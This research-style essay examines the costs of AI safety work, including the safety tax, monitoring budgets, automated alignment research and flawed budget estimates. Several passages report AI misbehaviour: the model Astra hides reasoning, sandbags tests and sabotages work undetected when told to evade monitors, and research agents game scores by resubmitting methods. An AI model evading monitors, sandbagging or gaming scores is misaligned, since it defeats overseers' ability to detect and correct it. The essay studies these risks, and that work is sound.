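How high the safety tax peaks probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay it. Cotton-Barratt thinks a tax that never exceeded 0.1% would be fairly easy to agree on, whereas a peak at which safety needed 1,000 times as much investment as capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one, because almost all additional work might have to go to safety for a while after a large jump in capability.

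Each level of acceptable risk also has its own curve. When engineers understand a danger well, these curves tend to lie close together, because adding a backup system may be enough to lower the risk further. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. The curves also leave out timing. Some safety work can't start until a certain capability exists, so a developer can't always get past the peak in required effort by starting early.

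### Why the average capability gives the wrong budget

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety work costs 1 unit today and that the cost doubles with each step in capability. Suppose also that 2 steps and 8 steps of progress are equally likely, so the average is 5. The work costs 4 units at 2 steps and 256 at 8, so the average cost is 130 units. A planner who budgets for 5 steps asks for 32 units, which is about a quarter of the average cost and an eighth of the cost if progress is fast.

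The size of this error depends on how steeply the cost rises. If the cost multiplies by *g* with each step, and the two possible outcomes lie *s* steps above and below the average, then the average cost is (*g*^*s* + *g*^−*s*) / 2 times the cost at the average capability. With *g* = 2 and *s* = 3, this ratio is about 4.1. With *g* = 1.2 and the same *s*, it is about 1.15, so the planner can use the average capability without much harm.

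| How the cost changes | 2 steps | 5 steps (average capability) | 8 steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each step | 4 | 32 | 256 | 130 |
| Rises by 20% with each step | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Doubles until step 5, then stays level | 4 | 32 | 32 | 18 |

If the required effort levels off, a planner who budgets for the average capability will instead ask for too much. If the effort peaks and then falls, a budget based only on the final capability will be too small. For example, if the required effort reached 32 units at step 5 and fell to 8 by step 8, a developer heading for step 8 would still need 32 units at step 5.

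### Paying only where the danger is

Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that a laboratory may need expensive safety measures for only a small part of its AI's work. If a much safer agent costs 100 times as much to run but does only 0.1% of the work, the total bill rises by about 10%. The extra money could pay for more computation to check each step, or for a model that the developer has vetted more thoroughly. According to Gooen, the usual objection to such measures, that a laboratory will lose customers to competitors that don't pay for them, assumes that the laboratory pays the extra cost on everything its AI does.

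The developer then has to find the dangerous tasks. Some are fairly obvious, such as work on training the next frontier model. The developer can also organise its work so that the dangerous part passes through few hands, much as a company gives only a few employees access to its bank account.

The saving disappears quickly if the dangerous share is larger. If 1% of the work is dangerous, the same agent doubles the total cost, and at 5% the cost is about six times as high. That share could well grow with capability, because a better agent can do serious damage in tasks where a weaker one could cause only minor problems. An agent that intended harm might also cause it during a task the developer had classed as harmless.

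OpenAI monitors everything Astra does with tools, so it doesn't have to pick out the dangerous tasks. A developer could combine the two approaches by running a cheap monitor on everything and the expensive agent on the most dangerous work. If the monitor added 5% to the bill and the agent 10%, together they would add only 15%.

### What a developer will give up

Whether a developer will use a safety measure also depends on how much usefulness it sacrifices. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. One way to measure the sacrifice is by lost speed. For example, a safety measure might set the developer back as much as slowing down all its staff and computers by 20%. Outsiders can improve such a developer's safety either by finding measures that sacrifice less usefulness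 or by persuading the developer to sacrifice more.

Suppose a developer will accept a 10% slowdown in its work. It will refuse to install a strong monitor that slows the work by 20%. If researchers then build a monitor that catches nearly as much but slows the work by only 5%, the developer will install that one and could still accept another 5% slowdown for something else. A research grant could therefore achieve more than a long campaign for a larger safety budget.

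This model fits a developer that takes the danger seriously but has a competitor close behind. It also fits employees who can threaten to quit, because they can ask for the measures that reduce the risk most for a given cost. It fits poorly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous. The developer will then choose whatever satisfies them, and its safety spending can rise without reducing the risk much. So a rise in spending is weak evidence that the required effort has risen.

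Redwood Research also expects little from a legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover, although such a limit would in principle make developers choose the most efficient measures. The post predicts that companies will impose a risk of around 10% or 20% a year, and that a government that believed the risk was that high would do something far more drastic than argue over the number.

### Tests that wear out

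Testing provides some of the clearest evidence that effort rises with capability. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours). Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person that long, so the estimate rested on very few tasks near the model's limit. METR had noticed that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

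Other tests have stopped being useful about as fast. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025 and declared it saturated about 14 months later. A testing centre that budgets for a test to last for years, as in the CAISI costing, could easily run out of money for replacements.

Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work that takes weeks often depends on other people and has goals that change along the way. People may also disagree about whether the result is good. Testers then need experts to judge the work, whereas a program could score a shorter task in seconds. METR added more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America.

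Rare failures are even more expensive to measure. METR doesn't report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because that would require many more tasks. A safety tester may need to detect failures far rarer than one in a hundred. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no misbehavior. At a made-up price of $10 per attempt, that costs $30,000. If the tasks are 40 times as long and the price rises in proportion, it costs $1.2 million.

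### Monitors that have to keep up

The cost of running a safety measure depends on whether it has to improve along with the best models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the prices of AI models from April 2024 to November 2025 with their scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the best available models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning.

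Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year for a filter that blocks requests for help with growing pathogens, and another $1 million for a monitor that watches its agents. On these trends, if the filter needs the same ability every year, its annual cost would fall to between $10,000 and $40,000 after two years. If the monitor has to be as capable as the newest agent, its annual cost would rise to between $9 million and $324 million. Gundlach and colleagues didn't study monitors, and the steepest trend may not last for two years, but such a monitor would clearly cost more than the filter. The monitoring budget therefore depends heavily on whether a weaker, cheaper monitor can catch a strong agent.

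Evidence from Astra makes that look harder. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without OpenAI's internal monitors catching it.

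However, Astra also seems to misbehave less. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement could come from better hiding, since the monitor can only flag what it notices. But most of the evidence of hiding comes from tests in which OpenAI asked for it. So alignment has plausibly improved while monitoring has become harder. In that case, a developer might need less work to deal with incidents and more to be sure that there are none.

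Monitoring could become more expensive as AI agents get better at hacking. A commenter on the Redwood post noted that agents can target many monitors, and worried that better hacking would undo much of what cheap control techniques now achieve.

### Letting AI do alignment research

The most hopeful evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure in other models, including lying under pressure, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and revealing private information.

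For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests and shared the score with the other agents. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

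For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. The best agent method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results.

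Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. But the comparison favours the agents, because they tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from the scores, while the people could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also tends to make a method look better than it is.

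In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. This brought the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

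The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have done more of it without being caught, so a developer that relies on such agents must also pay to monitor them.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents this kind of automation as increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace with AI that helps build itself. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about the pace. Their agents could try many ideas because each experiment took half an hour. More serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment far longer. Capability researchers can often get feedback more easily, so alignment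 may improve more slowly than capability.

### Research without a score

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered Anthropic's automated researchers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

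The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and their early ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

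The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing direction. The AIs seem to have been better at finding faults in research than at deciding what to do about them, although we can't tell from two bad papers whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders also compared the agents with people who had spent months on the same question, a much higher standard than eight hours of work. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same weaknesses. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

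The results are compatible with Anthropic's. An agent with a good test can look for a fix with little effort, but somebody still has to decide what to test and whether the test measures the right thing. Newsroom America reports that the models that failed to design useful evaluations for METR were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Suppose that a safety project costs $100,000, with $60,000 for finding fixes and $40,000 for designing tests and judging results. If agents do the first part at $4 an hour instead of $150, and take as many hours as people would, it costs $1,600 and the total falls to $41,600. But if the cost of tests and judgment doubles with each step in capability, the total is above $160,000 after two steps, even if finding fixes remains as cheap as before. AI labour would have lowered the bill at first without stopping it from rising. (All the numbers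 except the hourly rates are invented.)

Handing the judgment to AI as well could make an insufficient budget look sufficient. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. A developer that accepts a mistaken solution will stop paying for work it still needs, while one that fails to find a solution at least knows that more work remains.

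### What to measure

A developer could find out how fast the required effort grows by measuring the effort needed to reach the same safety result on successive generations of models. For example, the result could be a deception rate below 1 in 1,000 in tests that the model can't recognise as tests. For each generation, the developer would record the staff time, compute and calendar time, keeping upfront and running costs separate. If the total cost went from $10 million to $12 million to $13 million, it would be levelling off. If it went from $10 million to $20 million to $40 million, a fixed share of the developer's budget would soon be too small unless that budget also doubled with each generation.

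The developer should repeat the measurement with different amounts of AI labour. METR has a method for this in capability research, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper than people below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six AI models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made much faster. People needed about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, though this figure is very uncertain. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best were cheaper than people only for small projects.

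This result is also a reason to interpret Anthropic's experiment cautiously. Volunteers had already found many of the easy improvements before METR's agents started, and the agents made little progress even with a clear score to aim for. If the small models in Anthropic's experiment still had easy improvements left, AI labour may become less cost-effective as safety research advances.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them would be a poor substitute for measuring it. METR's report on Anthropic found that users of the company's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Test scores can also mislead, as Naam argues. A useful measurement would therefore include open-ended safety problems,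 judged by experts who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. The developer could also plant a flaw in a model and see how much it costs each team to find it.

Planners then have to compare the speed of safety research with the speed of capability research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Suppose AI makes capability research 1.9 times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast. In one year, capability research would make nearly 23 months of progress at the old pace and safety research would make 18, so safety would fall almost five months behind.

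These measurements would also let Gan's models use an observed figure for safety productivity instead of one inferred from a forecast. But they would cover only dangers that people already know how to look for, and steady costs over three generations couldn't rule out a peak in the fourth. The developer would have to repeat the measurements for each major model and include the cost in its safety budget.

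## When scenario and sector estimates give misleading budgets

A planner who knew exactly how fast the required effort grows could still set the wrong budget. Each estimate may be reasonable on its own while the total is far too low, because of how the planner combined the estimates, the assumptions they share, or who made them.

### Costs that rise together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government wants to protect five sectors from AI-enabled attacks. Each sector will cost $10 million with 80% probability and $100 million with 20% probability. A budget of $230 million pays for two expensive sectors and three cheap ones. If the five costs are independent, there is only a 6% chance that three or more sectors will be expensive and the budget will fall short.

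But a model that suddenly gets much better at finding software flaws threatens banks, hospitals and power companies at once. If one capability jump drives all five costs, the total is $50 million with 80% probability and $500 million with 20%. The same budget is then too small 20% of the time, by $270 million.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table, there is a 10% chance of a jump that makes every sector expensive. Without the jump, each sector has an 11% chance of becoming expensive for its own reasons, so its overall chance is still 20%.

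| What drives the costs | Chance that $230 million is too little | Shortfall, averaged over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes in each sector | 6% | $6 million |
| Partly a shared jump | 11% | $28 million |
| Only a shared jump | 20% | $54 million |

The expected cost is $140 million in all three rows, so reporting only that figure would hide the difference between them. Adding up a safe figure from each sector doesn't work either. If each of the five sectors asks for enough to cover its costs in 80% of cases, which is $10 million, the total is $50 million. That is enough 80% of the time if the costs move together, but only 33% of the time if they are independent.

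The planner should therefore add up the sectors within each scenario, as the World Bank did for climate adaptation, before working out probabilities. The government could also arrange in advance to borrow or reassign the missing $270 million after a jump.

### Work that falls between the estimates

The UN's climate estimate left out whole sectors, which a careful reader could have noticed from the list. A missing interaction between sectors is harder to notice, because each sector's estimate may look complete.

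Hospitals might plan their defences assuming that AI developers will keep dangerous models away from criminals, while the developers might choose cheaper safeguards assuming that hospitals can cope with some misuse. Each group would then be relying on protection that the other hasn't paid for. Sectors can also compete for the same people. If five sectors each plan to hire 200 security engineers and only 600 are available, at least 400 posts stay empty, and wages rise for the engineers who are hired.

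A planner can find some of these gaps by having each group write down what it expects the others to do, then sharing the lists with every group. The planner should also add a budget line for omissions, based on how much similar estimates have left out. The figure will be crude, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the estimates are complete.

### Scenarios that share an assumption

Using several scenarios protects a planner only against uncertainty in the things that vary between them. Forecasts of the number of large AI models are a good example, because part of them can now be checked. A testing centre could use such a forecast to decide how many people to hire. Some laws also impose duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

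In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. The scenarios differed in investment in the largest training run, the number of new models each year, and how many of them came close to the largest. They used the same assumptions about the price of computing, the length of training runs and how compute is spread over models, although Epoch AI allowed for some uncertainty in these.

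The evidence since then is incomplete. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. Of its 33 models, only two have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels one of these, for Claude Opus 4, speculative. Eight have no numerical estimate. An undated Epoch AI overview, in a copy from September 2026, still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so someone should have trained a model with about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP within a year of Grok 4. No such run is publicly known, though developers often don't disclose their training compute. The count of 30 could still be right if many models are just above the threshold.

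Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why the largest training runs stopped growing. Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, but it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found that they could improve a model more cheaply by training it to reason after pretraining. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a small fraction of the compute spent on research and development, so a developer can spend much more without training a larger model.

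Epoch AI's conservative scenario allowed for smaller training runs, but as a result of disappointing AI progress. Models actually kept improving quickly. A testing centre that used this scenario as its low-cost case could have correctly expected few large models but still underestimated its workload. All three scenarios used training compute as a proxy for capability, and it became a less reliable one.

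Comparing forecasts may not reveal a problem like this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also predicts how many models will pass such thresholds up to 2028, but it takes most of its data from Epoch AI's database, so agreement between the two would prove little.

A better check is to find a statement that is true in every scenario and write another scenario in which it is false. Here, the extra scenario could have been one in which the most dangerous model of 2026 uses less training compute than the largest model of 2025. The planner also has to estimate how much testing the forecast implies. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, but a tester would have to examine both.

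### Prices and threats from the last generation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold fit the frontier reasonably well in 2023, when GPT-4 used about twice as much. According to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They warned that the fixed threshold might soon become unsuitable.

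Epoch AI's 33 models came from about a dozen developers, so the assumption still held in mid-2025, but barely. By April 2026, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), people expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission now describes the threshold as under review. If a regulator hired enough people for a handful of frontier models, they could spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier.

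The old threshold can also miss dangerous models. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that none of the European or US threshold rules it compares accounts for inference. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU threshold, so a budget based on the number of models above the threshold would include no money to test it.

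Prices go out of date as well. The cost of AI agents for the median OpenAI researcher rose by 62% from September to October, so a budget based on September's price would have covered only about three-fifths of October's bill. The planner should date every price, record which model generation each threat estimate refers to, and recalculate both when the next generation arrives.

### Money that comes too late

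An accurate budget still fails if nobody can spend it in time. Long lead times are one cause, and a large reserve doesn't necessarily help. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, describes a programme to replace Denmark's railway signalling. Its managers first assured the government that they would deliver on time and within budget. Over the next two years, new managers announced that they would use up the whole 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late, and reduce the project's ambitions.

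AI developers have had the same difficulty with chips. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would use at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. It could raise more money, but that wouldn't get another data centre built by the summer.

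A safety team can have this problem with staff. Suppose a testing centre has 40 people, gets enough money for 185, and can add five a month after replacing those who leave. (The 40 and the five are invented.) It needs 29 months to fill the posts. At $350,000 a post, it spends about $25 million of its first-year budget of $65 million. The other $40 million is unspent because most of the work hasn't started, but it might look like evidence that the centre asked for too much.

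The planner should therefore show how much the centre can spend each quarter and what it will have working by the end of that quarter. If hiring is slow, some of the first year's money could go to outside contracts or early equipment orders.

### Estimators with something to gain

The people who make an estimate often care how large it is. A high figure helps a safety team that wants more staff, while an agency seeking approval for a programme benefits from a low one. Companies that will have to pay to comply with a rule have a reason to make it look expensive.

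Estimates of the work required by a proposed reporting rule differed widely. Under President Biden, a Commerce Department bureau wanted companies with very advanced models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. According to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, three trade groups objected that this was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even if a lawyer did all 333 hours at about $100 an hour, the wage used in a California estimate, the bureau's figure would come to only about $33,500 per company.

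The critics had an interest in a high number, but the official estimate could still be wrong. Neither side had observed what the work would take. The government has since revoked the executive order behind the rule, so there will be no actual cost to compare with either estimate.

Rinehart also reviews California's estimates for new privacy rules. Most of that work isn't safety work as defined here, but the method is similar to costing by scenario. The economists assumed that a risk assessment would take a company 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They then assumed the rule would apply to 25%, 50% or 100% of 52,326 companies, which gave first-year totals of $89 million, $177 million or $354 million. They used the average, $207 million.

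Rinehart reasonably objects to the average. The share of companies a rule covers depends largely on how officials write it, so averaging three shares may give the cost of a rule that nobody has proposed. Rinehart also thinks many small companies would hire consultants, at about $148 an hour. If they all did, the cost would rise to $929 million, more than ten times the lowest official figure, even though the number of hours would stay the same.

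However, Rinehart's own ten-year totals seem ten times too high. The official estimate for risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At Rinehart's 2% discount rate, ten years of assessments would cost about $450 million to $700 million, not the $4 billion to $7 billion in the review. Even if every year cost as much as the first, the total would be $2.1 billion.

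Rinehart then sought alternative estimates from language models, asking each to play a compliance officer and say how many hours the work would take. The table gives their answers for the first year.

| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

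Rinehart concludes that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", but ChatGPT's first-year figures were partly or wholly below the official ones. For later years in California, all three models gave more hours than the state did. Officials may underestimate recurring work, or the models may have similar training data, in which companies complain about paperwork more often than they praise it. The test can't show which estimator is best without measured hours from real companies. A language model may still be useful for listing tasks that an official forgot.

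Official estimates have been both too low and too high. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Doubling every official figure would therefore make some of them less accurate. A funder would learn more by asking the estimators what they predicted last time and what the work ended up costing.

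### Comparing an estimate with past projects

Planners of railways and bridges have a much longer record of comparing forecast costs with actual costs. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. He also found that the forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

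Flyvbjerg argues that poor data alone can't explain cost overruns, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improve. The other explanations are optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs to get approval. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics whom TransportXtra quotes, accept that overruns are common but say that his sample is unrepresentative, the starting point for measuring overruns is ambiguous, and there is no evidence that lying is the main cause.

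The starting point matters because a project's stated cost is usually lower in its first announcement than in the signed contract. Flyvbjerg's argument from one-sided errors is also weaker than it seems, since an honest planner who forgets something will nearly always forget a cost rather than a saving. But a funder can use planners' record without deciding whether they lie.

In reference-class forecasting, the planner collects similar past projects, works out how far each one exceeded its estimate, and uses that distribution to adjust the new estimate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop the idea, once worked with a team writing a school curriculum that expected to need another 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's expert about similar projects, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on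 anyway, and the project took eight years.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that British planners first applied the method in 2004, to a proposed Edinburgh tram line initially estimated at £320 million, and later to Crossrail, a £16 billion railway in London. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) found that the average overrun on major British projects fell from 38% to 5% after the government required the method. British projects also met their budgets more often than planned, while American projects, most of which didn't use the method, met theirs less often than planned. In a separate comparison on real projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method predicted both cost and time better than the usual methods.

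Park took the earlier figure from a government review because the original records no longer existed. Overruns can also shrink without projects becoming cheaper. If planners add 38% to every budget, the overruns disappear even if projects cost the same as before. Park lists other objections, including that managers may spend a generous reserve simply because they have it, and that planners may lower their first estimates if they know somebody will raise them later.

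For AI safety, the method suits work that resembles something people have done before. For example, large British projects used to exceed their budgets by 38%. Adding that percentage to the set-up cost of the proposed CAISI+ centre would raise it from $155–275 million to $214–380 million. Secure government laboratories would be a better comparison, but even this rough one suggests that the original range may be too low.

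Alignment research has no obvious reference class. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing one is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that past projects may not predict extreme outcomes. Past railway overruns mostly had separate causes, whereas a capability jump would be a shared cause of overruns across projects. Adjusting a budget for past overruns can correct for ordinary optimism, but the planner still needs scenarios for a capability jump.

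### What a wrong total is still good for

Defenders of these estimates can concede all of this and still argue that a budget can be useful even if its total is wrong. As an invented example, suppose two measures remove the same amount of risk, and a planner estimates that monitoring will cost $20 million and a secure facility $60 million. If both cost twice as much as estimated, monitoring is still the better purchase. The order changes only if the errors are very different, for example if monitoring costs more than triple its estimate while the facility's estimate is correct. That could happen if the monitor has to keep up with the newest agents, so the planner should rank the measures separately for each scenario.

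An estimate also gives critics something to correct. Rinehart could recalculate California's costs because the economists published their hours, wages and number of companies. Readers can see the tenfold error in Rinehart's totals for the same reason. If the state had only said that compliance would be "affordable", critics would have had no figures to correct.

Finally, planners can revise estimates on a schedule. British guidance on how much to add to transport cost estimates dates from 2004, and the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) recalculates the additions with more data. A sixteen-year gap may be tolerable for roads, but a planner for AI should probably revise the main prices every six months and whenever a model passes an agreed trigger.

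This defence is convincing as long as people use the estimate for these purposes. It fails if a legislature puts the total into a five-year budget and ignores its conditions. The planner can make that less likely by presenting the total with an expiry date and the two or three assumptions that affect it most.

### Questions to put to a safety budget

A reader who can't redo the calculation can still ask the planner a few questions:

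- If the most expensive item doubled in cost because models improved faster than expected, which other items would rise with it?
- What does each sector expect other sectors to do, and have they agreed to pay for it?
- What is true in every scenario, and what would the work cost if it were false?
- Which models do the prices and threats refer to, and when did somebody last check them?
- How many people, chips and finished facilities will the money provide in 6, 12 and 24 months?
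- Who made the estimate, who gains if it is high or low, and how accurate were their previous ones?
- What did similar projects cost, compared with their first estimates?
- If only half the money arrives, what will the planner buy first, and is half of each measure worth having?
- On what date, or after what event, will the planner replace the estimate?
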